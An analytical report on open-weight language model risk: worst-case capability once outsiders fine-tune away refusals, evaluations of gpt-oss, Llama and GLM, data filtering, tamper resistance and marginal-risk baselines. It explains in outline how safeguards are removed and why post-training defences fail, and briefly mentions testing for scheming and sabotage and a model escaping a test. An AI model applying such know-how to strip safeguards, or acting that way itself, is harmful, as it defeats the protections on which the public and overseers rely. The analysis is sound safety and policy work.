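Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so the version that does harm may differ from the version its developer tested. A fraud gang might train the model to stop refusing requests, and a better-funded group might also teach it more about viruses or software flaws. The developer of a closed model can assess one system, with its filters and monitoring, as it intends to run it, but as Tse and colleagues point out, the developer of an open-weight model has to consider the whole range of versions that others might make.

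Many developers have tested only the version they publish. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier open releases for judging harm by how often the released model refused unsafe requests, because outsiders can change how often it refuses. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed.

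Testing a model through a hosted service can mislead even if nobody alters the weights, because most refusals may come from the host's filters. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle cybersecurity requests, all but 28 of the closed models' 5,614 refusals came from the provider's filters or from a switch to a fallback model. Provider filters also caused most refusals in most set-ups in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biology test. Some of the closed models might have refused anyway if the filters had let the requests through. But Claude Opus 4.8 used about 247,000 tokens on average before a filter stopped it, which suggests that it would have continued without the filter. The open-weight MiMo V2.6 Pro had ten refusals, all from its host's filter, which is absent when people run MiMo on their own machines.

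### Defining the worst case

Worst-case capability is the most that a capable outsider with a stated budget could get from the weights after modifying them. In symbols,

*K*(*B*) = max *S*(*m*), over every version *m* in *M*(*B*)

where *S*(*m*) is a version's score on a test of some dangerous ability, and *M*(*B*) is the set of versions that someone with budget *B* could make. The budget covers money, computing, data and skill. The published model is itself in the set, since using it unchanged costs nothing extra, so *K* is never lower than the published model's score. It also can't fall as the budget grows, because a richer outsider can still do everything a poorer one can.

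A developer can test only some of these versions. If it makes three and they score 35, 42 and 40, it knows that *K* is at least 42, but somebody else might still make one that scores 60. Strictly, then, tests on modified models give a better lower bound on the worst case, although Tse and colleagues write that they give "tighter upper bounds". To argue for an upper bound, the developer needs a further reason to think that untested methods would do no better, such as evidence that several very different methods all levelled off at about the same score.

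Outsiders also get many more attempts than the developer. Suppose each new method has an independent 1 per cent chance of pushing a model past a danger threshold. A developer that tries 20 methods has an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99²⁰), while outsiders who try 500 have a chance of over 99 per cent. The gap would be smaller in practice because real methods resemble each other. But outsiders have years to work on the weights, and they can use training methods invented after the developer ran its tests.

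A single dangerous version shows that the weights can be made dangerous, while a series of harmless ones leaves the question open. This asymmetry supports the suggestion in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) that evaluations are better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. The paper proposes profiling likely attackers before release, which would at least give developers a more realistic basis for choosing *B*.

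The budget should reflect the most capable person likely to modify the model and share the result, since a typical user only has to download it. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team could remove the safeguards and publish the altered copy for ordinary users. If the work costs $100,000 and 10,000 people use the result, that is $10 per user, and only the first team pays.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

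Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, tried to find the worst case for gpt-oss before the company published its weights in August 2025. They imagined an outsider with strong technical skills, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They tested a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

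The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, while its general ability remained largely intact. They then trained it for each of two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used web browsing, public and internal datasets, and laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

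The biology results show that testing the published version can be misleading. Published gpt-oss scored zero on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent, though it still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The researchers compared the modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. Modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing.

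Cyber training achieved much less. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. A well-equipped group might accept that many attempts when searching published code for flaws on its own machines, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live hospital network would probably attract attention.

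These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. The study is evidence of what OpenAI's methods could achieve in 2025, but it doesn't establish a limit on what anyone could achieve. The researchers acknowledge that their cyber training included no real, previously unknown flaws, that their tools were basic, and that they didn't retrain the model on the biology text OpenAI had filtered out. They also left rival open models unmodified, so the comparison understates what those models could do and makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them.

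Generalising from the weak cyber result would be a mistake. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai created GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the new model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks. Z.ai has data and staff that most outsiders lack, so we can't infer from this what a criminal gang could have done with GLM-5.2. But less than two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, further training had raised their cyber ability enough to change the company's release plans.

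### Larger models have more to unlock

Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. They estimate capability by multiplying two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on related test questions

The researchers measured accuracy with a multiple-choice test of harmless questions that require similar knowledge. Models rarely refuse such questions, so the researchers could measure a model's knowledge separately from its tendency to refuse.

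The researchers applied this to Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Most of the published versions complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous biology requests, though one 70-billion-weight model complied more often. After the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95 per cent. Accuracy barely changed, so the safety training had restrained the models without removing their knowledge. Accuracy increased with model size, from about 55 per cent in the smallest to 85 per cent in the largest.

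If both of those models complied with 95 per cent of requests after modification, their scores would be 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards, nearly all the models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. A developer that tested only its published versions would therefore see almost no increase in danger from the smallest model to the largest.

The measure probably understates how much size matters, because a model can get 25 per cent of four-choice questions right by guessing. Rescaling accuracy with (*a* − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, so that guessing scores zero, gives 0.40 for the smallest model and 0.80 for the largest, which means that on this scale the largest model makes twice as much knowledge available to an attacker.

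Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same trend, but only two model families were tested, and both had fairly simple safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied the two measurements to get their estimate, and they acknowledge that it will be too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones.

The method of removing safeguards also affected the result. Fine-tuning typically lowered accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in larger models. A method that edits the weights without further training left accuracy about the same. A developer that tried only fine-tuning might wrongly conclude that an attacker would have to accept a noticeably worse model.

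### Inkling and GLM-5.2

Thinking Machines used a version of this approach before publishing Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. Its July 2026 post, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, describes internal tests, a fine-tuning study and work by four outside organisations. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI examined weapons-related and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

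For the fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests. These variants gave no help with weapons or cyber tasks beyond what existing open-weight models offered, and the company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk. The test seems narrower than OpenAI's, because the post describes removing refusals but not training the models to be better at biology or hacking. The post also gives no scores or budget for the modified versions, so outsiders can't tell how hard the company looked for the worst case, although the four outside testers make the overall conclusion more credible.

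GLM-5.2 needed less modification. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that the most capable model isn't necessarily the riskiest.

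CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported less stark results for GLM-5.2. It found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison, which implies that they blocked some. It also found that GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) than other Chinese open-weight models. The two evaluations probably differ because they used different questions. CAISI adds that people who host the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks.

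If a model never refuses a task, removing its refusals won't improve its performance on that task, so an ordinary test already shows what an attacker could achieve by removing them. SaferAI's low scores for GLM-5.2 are therefore better evidence of what an attacker could do with it than equally low scores for a heavily guarded model would be. The results don't cover the further training that produced GLM-5.3.

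Developers can at least report refusals separately from correct answers, so that readers can tell whether a model scored badly because it couldn't answer the questions or because it refused to. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the Beam model with twelve open models, does this for several biology tests.

### A stricter threshold for open weights

A safety threshold is a level of dangerous capability above which a developer should add protections or hold back a model. Tse and colleagues argue that this threshold should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. They base the argument on four dimensions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had already used the first three to analyse models in general.

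A model's deployment environment is where people use it and under what controls. A developer that keeps its weights closed can apply the same filters everywhere. Published weights may end up in a hospital's software or on a private server with no oversight, so people are more likely to misuse the same ability without anyone stopping them.

A threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish between threat sources that are ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced organisations that can match a model developer's own staff. Publishing the weights gives all of them access at once.

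Enabling capability is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. For this factor, Tse and colleagues want developers to use worst-case capability, including what a well-resourced group could add by fine-tuning. Societal resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, determines how much of the danger from the other three factors a society can absorb.

A simple model shows why the threshold might fall. Suppose a hosted service stops a fraction *b* of attempts at misuse, and each remaining attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If people make *N* attempts against the service and *N*ₒ with published weights, which stop none of them, the expected number of successes is equal when

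*p*ₒ = *p* × (1 − *b*) × *N* ÷ *N*ₒ

If the service stops 90 per cent of attempts and publication doesn't change the number of attempts, the acceptable chance of success per attempt is a tenth as high for open weights. If publication doubles the number of attempts, it falls to a twentieth. If defenders then use the same weights to halve every attacker's chance of success, it returns to a tenth. These values are illustrative.

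The argument depends on closed models' safeguards being effective. If they stop only 20 per cent of attempts, the acceptable chance for open weights is 80 per cent of the closed figure, which leaves little reason for a much stricter threshold. Tse and colleagues concede that closed models are less well protected than the simple contrast suggests, since customers can sometimes override the safeguards through fine-tuning services.

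A developer could also count the same danger twice. Suppose the threshold for a closed model is a score of 60 on some test, outsiders could add 12 points to an open model by modifying it, and the lack of monitoring justifies a further margin of 8. The developer should worry if the published version scores above 40, or if the worst-case version scores above 52. Applying the limit of 40 to the worst-case version would subtract the 12 points twice. Tse and colleagues avoid this error by stating their stricter threshold in terms of the model as released, but a developer could easily make it when combining that threshold with a worst-case test.

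The framework gives no figure for how much lower the threshold should be and leaves developers to make an overall judgement across the four dimensions. That is reasonable when nobody can measure most of the quantities, but it makes it easy for a developer that wants to publish to decide in its own favour. Resilience is especially problematic because a published model becomes available in every country at once, including those that are slow to patch their hospitals' software and have no say in the decision.

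### Leaving knowledge out of training

A developer can lower a model's worst-case capability by preventing it from learning something during training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known public test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, trained models from scratch on the rest, and then tried to teach the models what they had removed.

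The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two terms from a list, which another language model had drawn from about 24,000 documents on dangerous biology. It left more than 90 per cent of training documents unflagged. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small classifier then read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

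The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of those in the main training set. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated ability. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The researchers report that attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods in several hundred steps or fewer.

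This is strong evidence that filtering outlasts safeguards added later, but the attack used little computing. With the formula and chip speed used earlier, training a 6.9-billion-weight model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or nine hours on one H100. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, assumed an outsider with at least a million dollars to spend on computing.

Such an outsider might try to restore all the missing text. That text is 8.4 per cent of the original data, so training on it would take about the same share of the original computation. For the example model described earlier, this would cost roughly $700,000, compared with $8.4 million for pre-training. The cost could be lower, since the strict filter deliberately removed a lot of harmless text that an attacker wouldn't need. The attacker would still have to find the right documents and get the training to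 work. Filtering could therefore turn an afternoon's work into a serious project, which would deter most people but probably not a determined state.

### Anthropic's study and later work

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using a small language model they had trained to recognise it. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing gives 25 per cent, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on tests of harmless abilities did not drop significantly.

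The unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, so the result is hard to extend to a model that answers most questions testing that knowledge correctly. Chen and colleagues also left resistance to fine-tuning for future work. O'Brien has described their results as similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*. Both studies found that filtering can reduce dangerous knowledge with little loss of other abilities, but only *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the reduction persists after an attack.

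Anthropic's team also had trouble deciding what to remove. The classifier that was most accurate on artificial examples was a much larger model given written instructions. When the researchers used it to double-check the small model's choices, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real training documents differ from the artificial ones and that harmful text is hard to define in instructions.

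OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that removing only part of the material may achieve little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half and filtered out some hazardous text. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been cut this way, and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Half of a large body of text may be enough to learn from.

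Researchers at Anthropic and Stanford have since tried filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* reports that this made learning the unwanted subject take 7,000 times as much computation, with little effect on related fields. The unwanted subject was medicine, as a harmless stand-in, and the model had 1.8 billion weights, less than a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The result supports the general idea but doesn't repeat *Deep Ignorance* on a model as large as those developers now publish. In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues still say that research hasn't established how to scale up reliable methods for choosing what to filter.

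The evidence is thin partly because each test requires training a model from scratch. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that most academic and non-profit groups cannot afford such work. Companies can, she said, but they keep the details of their training secret.

### Open books and ordinary code

O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when someone included it in the prompt or supplied it through a search tool. This weakness matters more for agents, because they routinely look things up. More capable models are likely to make better use of the information they are given.

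The researchers combined filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. The combination helped against attackers who supplied the missing information in the prompt, but none of the defences tested withstood an attacker who also fine-tuned the model. Filtering is therefore most useful where the information is hard to find or an attacker wouldn't know what to look for, and less useful against someone who already has the right papers and needs help following them.

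Cyber skill is harder to filter out than biological knowledge. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology rests on experimental findings, such as which conditions work for a given procedure, and that a model learns these from specific documents. Finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding the program, which is also what makes a model useful to programmers. A developer that removed enough code from the training data to prevent a model from finding flaws would also make it less useful for programming. Even in biology, Thinking Machines considers it an open question whether dangerous skill can be separated from ordinary skill, because a strong general model might work out some of what a filter removed.

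The gpt-oss study suggests the same. If models do poorly at cyber tasks mainly because they plan badly and use tools clumsily, a model that improves at planning and tool use will also get better at hacking, without more training on hacking itself.

Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which provides a rough real-world test of data filtering. Moonshot reported that the restricted model kept about nine-tenths of the unrestricted one's score on cyber problems. But filtering the later training couldn't remove whatever K3, the model it started from, had already learned. A cleaner test would be to filter the data from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, and then measure how much ordinary programming ability the model kept.

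### Safeguards added after pre-training

Developers would prefer a safeguard they could add to a finished model, which would save them the cost of training a new one. The evidence from Tse and colleagues' survey and *Deep Ignorance* is mostly discouraging.

| Method | What the developer does | What happens once outsiders have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Leaves dangerous text out of pre-training | Held up in small models against modest retraining; fails if the user supplies the information |
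| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | A small amount of further training removes it |
| Tamper-resistant training | Trains the model so that harmful fine-tuning has less effect | Has tended to fail within several hundred steps |
| Unlearning | Trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge | Often hides knowledge that a little fine-tuning brings back |
| Withheld modules | Confines a skill to one part of the model and leaves that part out of the release | Researchers have shown it only at small scale |

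Tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a safeguard nearly as expensive as training a new model. Current methods fall far short of this. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to test one prominent version because it was costly and delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it failed under attack and harmed the model's other abilities. Dombrowski and colleagues note that small changes in an attacker's settings can defeat safeguards that had seemed resistant. Like a worst-case test, a claim of resistance covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

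Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning the material in the first place. Unlearning tries to remove it after training, but the model often still contains it in a form that ordinary questions don't reach. This would explain why fine-tuning on a few unrelated examples can be enough to restore it. Even if a developer erased the knowledge completely, a capable model could relearn it from information in a prompt.

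Withheld modules are appealing because a developer could publish a model without its dangerous part and keep the full version for vetted users. If the method worked for large models, it could cost less than training two separate ones. But a thief could still take the withheld part from the developer's servers, and the separation would need to be clean enough that the published part couldn't easily relearn the dangerous skill.

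Anyone running the weights can switch off software that screens prompts and answers, but Tse and colleagues expect such software to prevent some accidents and deter unsophisticated misuse. They also mention encryption and hardware locks that would let only authorised users run or modify a model. Nobody has demonstrated these on a leading model, and weights that need the developer's permission to run would no longer be open in the usual sense.

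The evidence is stronger for data filtering than for any of these methods, but the developer has to choose the filter before pre-training and can measure the worst case only once a model exists. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the safety gap in advance, allowing for its growth with model size. A developer could train small models on filtered and unfiltered data, attack both, and use the difference to decide what to leave out of the large model's training data. If it skips this step and finds dangerous knowledge in the finished model, it may have to pay for pre-training again or keep the weights private.

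## Choosing the comparison for added risk

A worst-case test gives a developer some idea of what outsiders could do with its weights, but a high score isn't always a reason to keep them private. If attackers can already download a model that is just as useful to them, releasing another may make little difference. Marginal risk is the risk a decision adds to what would exist without it. To estimate it, a developer has to choose a baseline situation for comparison, and this choice can matter as much as the test results.

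### Two decisions, two baselines

A developer decides first whether to train a model and later whether to publish it. If *R* is the expected harm per year in a given situation, then

risk added by training = *R*(model held) − *R*(no model)

risk added by publication = *R*(model public) − *R*(model held)

Suppose cyberattacks on hospitals cause expected harm of 100 a year without the model, in whatever unit is convenient. If the developer trains the model and keeps it private, the figure rises to 101, because someone may steal the weights or the model may break out of a test. If the developer publishes, the figure rises to 108. Training therefore adds 1 and publication adds 7. (All these numbers are invented.)

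A developer deciding whether to publish should compare 108 with 101, not 100, because the difference between 100 and 101 is risk that exists even while the weights stay on its servers. A developer that plans to publish later should include the expected risk from publication when deciding whether to train. If the chance of publication is 60 per cent, the added risk from training is 1 + 0.6 × 7, or 5.2.

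When the baseline is the held model, poor security can also make publication look less risky. If the developer guards the private weights so badly that expected harm is already 105, publishing them seems to add only 3. A fairer baseline is the model held as securely as the developer could reasonably manage.

Now suppose a rival has already published a similar model:

| | No rival model | Rival's model already public |
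|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without the model | 100 | 107 |
| Expected harm if the model is held | 101 | 107.3 |
| Expected harm if the model is public | 108 | 108 |
| Added by training | 1 | 0.3 |
| Added by publication | 7 | 0.7 |

Holding the model now adds less risk than before, because a thief gains little by stealing a model similar to one that anyone can download for free. Publishing it adds a tenth as much risk as before, although the model is the same and the expected harm after its release is still 108.

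Both results are correct. The developer can't recall the rival's weights, so withholding its own model would reduce expected harm by only 0.7. But 0.7 is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the world has become. If the two developers published in the same week, each could say that its own release added almost nothing, even though together they raised expected harm from 101 to 108.

### Six steps for one kind of misuse

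Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess marginal risk for one kind of misuse at a time. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
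5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps with open models of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The first step matters because broad labels can combine threats that need separate answers. "Cyber risk", for example, covers both finding flaws in software and writing malware.

The researchers applied the steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies are insufficient to show that open models increase the risk, though the researchers stress that this doesn't make them wrong. One study had found that an open model could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. But such information was also on the internet, so the finding didn't show how much the model added to the risk.

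Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two threats. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open one. They considered the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but someone can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and share it with others who have no editing skills. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, and the images had already harmed people. The researchers thought it more feasible to target the fine-tuned models and the spread of the images than to stop image models in general from circulating.

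The cyber verdict dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. That assumption is now harder to believe. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's report of April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. This is a reason to repeat the analysis, though it isn't evidence that open models have already added much risk, because Mythos Preview is closed.

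Views on biological risk have changed in a similar way. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) stated that no current model, open or closed, helped with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

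The framework covers misuse after publication, so it doesn't help decide whether to train a model. Kapoor and colleagues also say it isn't a complete method for deciding whether to release one, because it doesn't compare risks with benefits, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### A narrower test for policy

In its advice to the US president, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It had to exceed the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models. It also had to come from future open models and add to the risk from those already public.

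The last condition has the same effect as the rival in the example, which reduces 7 to 0.7. The condition makes sense for a government considering restrictions, since restrictions work best on weights that nobody has published yet. But it also excludes the risk from earlier releases from the calculation, however large that risk is.

NTIA found it difficult to show that any risk met all three conditions, because most research examines models that are already released. It concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to monitor the risks. It also acknowledged that strong enough evidence to justify restrictions might emerge only after someone had released a model with the dangerous ability. If the model's weights were open, it would then be too late to restrict it, a serious drawback of waiting for proof of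 marginal risk.

### Inkling and the models already public

Thinking Machines compared Inkling with existing open-weight models and judged it unlikely to add material risk. This was a reasonable baseline. The company says that comparable or stronger models in the dangerous fields were already available to download, so withholding Inkling would have denied attackers little.

Thinking Machines called such a finding "important but not sufficient". Two models with the same peak ability may differ in how easily people can use it, so the company also considered whether Inkling's use of images and sound, suitability for customisation or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. This is closer to what Kapoor and colleagues ask for than comparing test scores alone.

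The reasoning has two weaknesses. Thinking Machines doesn't say how large an increase would be "material", so outsiders can't tell whether it found no increase or a small one. The baseline also includes models whose developers may never have tested them with the safeguards removed. If one of those models was too dangerous to release, a later model could be just as dangerous and still pass.

Thinking Machines adds that a model held back today can become less risky as the world changes. This could happen because hospitals patch their software, which lowers expected harm. It could also happen because a rival publishes something equally dangerous, which would make the withheld model look safer by comparison even though expected harm had risen. A developer that reconsiders a withheld model should say which of these has happened.

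### How long a baseline lasts

A comparison with existing open models goes out of date when somebody releases a better open model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how quickly open models were catching up with closed ones in cyber skills.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, from exercises for people with little security experience to problems for specialists with ten years of it. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared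 with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in cyber skills is near the top of AISI's range. Some older estimates were longer. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* quotes responses to its 2024 consultation that put the general lag at between six months and a year and a half. These estimates didn't measure cyber skills specifically, so they are only loosely comparable.

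The lag helps to estimate what a developer would add by publishing a model as capable as the best closed ones. Suppose that a similar open model would have appeared anyway after *T* months. With the invented figures from before, publication adds harm at a rate of 7 a year until then and 0.7 a year afterwards. Over the first year, this comes to

7 × *T*/12 + 0.7 × (12 − *T*)/12

The result is 2.8 if *T* is four months and 4.4 if it is seven, compared with 7 if no similar model appears. On these assumptions, much of the effect of publication is to make a risk arrive earlier than it otherwise would.

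AISI describes the lag between the best closed models and open ones as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the closed models can act before others get the same abilities without the safeguards. A developer that publishes an open model at the frontier takes that time away. A developer also can't treat the lag as fixed when judging its own release, because it depends on what developers decide. If the makers of the strongest open models all waited six months longer to publish, the lag would grow by about six months.

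AISI tested the models on simulated networks with no active defenders and made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than its estimate suggests. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jump in ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A later joint test with CAISI, its American counterpart, suggests that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not matched it. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models. A baseline may therefore last longer for the most dangerous skills than for ordinary ones.

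A lower price can add risk even when ability doesn't change. AISI calculated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, although each would probably get less far. A developer that compares only the best scores would miss this added risk.

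Tse and colleagues propose basing the scrutiny of an open model on how it compares with the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the frontier would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches it would get standard evaluations, and one well below it would get light checks. This puts the most effort into the releases that could change the most. But the frontier moves, so a developer could wait a year and publish the same weights with much less scrutiny. That would be justified if defenders had used the year to prepare, but the comparison with the frontier doesn't show whether they had.

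### Small steps that add up

Every open release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose that five developers release models in turn, and each release raises expected harm by 2 per cent. If expected harm starts at 100, the first release raises it to 102, and the fifth raises it from 108.2 to 110.4. Each developer can truthfully say that it added only 2 per cent, but the total has risen by about 10 per cent, and after 35 such releases it would have doubled.

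A rule against adding more than 3 per cent at a time would let all five through. A limit of 5 per cent above the original level would stop the third, which takes the total to 106.1. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, calls this problem "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Tse and colleagues cite Bengio and colleagues' warning that small increases across successive releases can compound into a substantial one, even when each looks acceptable. They also cite Bengio and colleagues for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the additional risk, so the warning isn't a general case against open release.

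Imprecise tests make the problem worse. If tests can't detect an increase smaller than 5 per cent, all five developers would honestly report no measurable change. Real differences between models can be about this small. OpenAI's modified gpt-oss beat DeepSeek's R1-0528 in biology by roughly 3 to 5 points. OpenAI published only the unmodified weights, but outsiders could try similar training on them, so the next developer could argue for using the modified model's higher score as its baseline.

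The five-step example may also overstate the added risk. An attacker who already has a good model gains little from four more like it, so each release will add less risk unless it is more capable, cheaper or easier to use than the last. A long series of equivalent models is much less worrying than one in which each model is slightly better at finding flaws.

In 2024, NTIA favoured marginal analysis to avoid rules that were stricter for open models than for other systems with similar risks and benefits. But it also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

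One remedy is a fixed baseline, such as the level of risk in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this gives a clear standard but could hold back careful developers while others carry on. It adds that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Its members had made different choices by June 2025. Anthropic measured risk before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Meta asked whether a model would make "net new" outcomes possible. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor had released a similar model without comparable ones, provided that overall risk didn't rise meaningfully and OpenAI remained more protective than the competitor. The requirement to remain more protective is hard to apply to open weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove most safeguards. A developer could meet it mainly by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model.

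### Rivals, totals and defenders

Developers can reply that they don't control their rivals. Once the rival in the example has published its model, a developer that withholds its own prevents 0.7 of harm but gives up every benefit of release. The Forum also notes that an irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone, and it seems unfair to hold a careful developer responsible for that shift.

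This reply is sound but incomplete, because a release can also influence what rivals do. They can build on the published weights, or point to them when defending a release of their own. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that publication leads another developer to release a model that adds 5. The expected addition is then 0.7 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.7, more than twice the original estimate. A developer that cites its rivals' behaviour as a reason to publish should include its own effect on them in its estimate.

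Another reply is that a developer could report that its release adds 0.7, while a public body separately reports that the total risk stands at 108. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether cumulative growth in abilities has changed the right threshold for release. A government is better placed to do this because it can gather evidence from every company. NTIA recommended that the US government maintain a set of indicators and thresholds, watch the lag between closed and open models, and prepare to restrict access if the risks grew.

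Total risk is difficult to track, however. NTIA says that marginal risks and benefits would be extremely hard to quantify even with a perfect forecast of what models will be able to do, and total risk is unlikely to be easier. A limit on the total also restricts whichever developer releases last, regardless of how much risk it adds. With a ceiling of 105, a government would block the developer that adds 0.7, after the rival responsible for most of the increase has already published. A high total may be a better reason to reduce harm from all models at once, for instance by paying for hospitals to fix their software, than to stop the next release.

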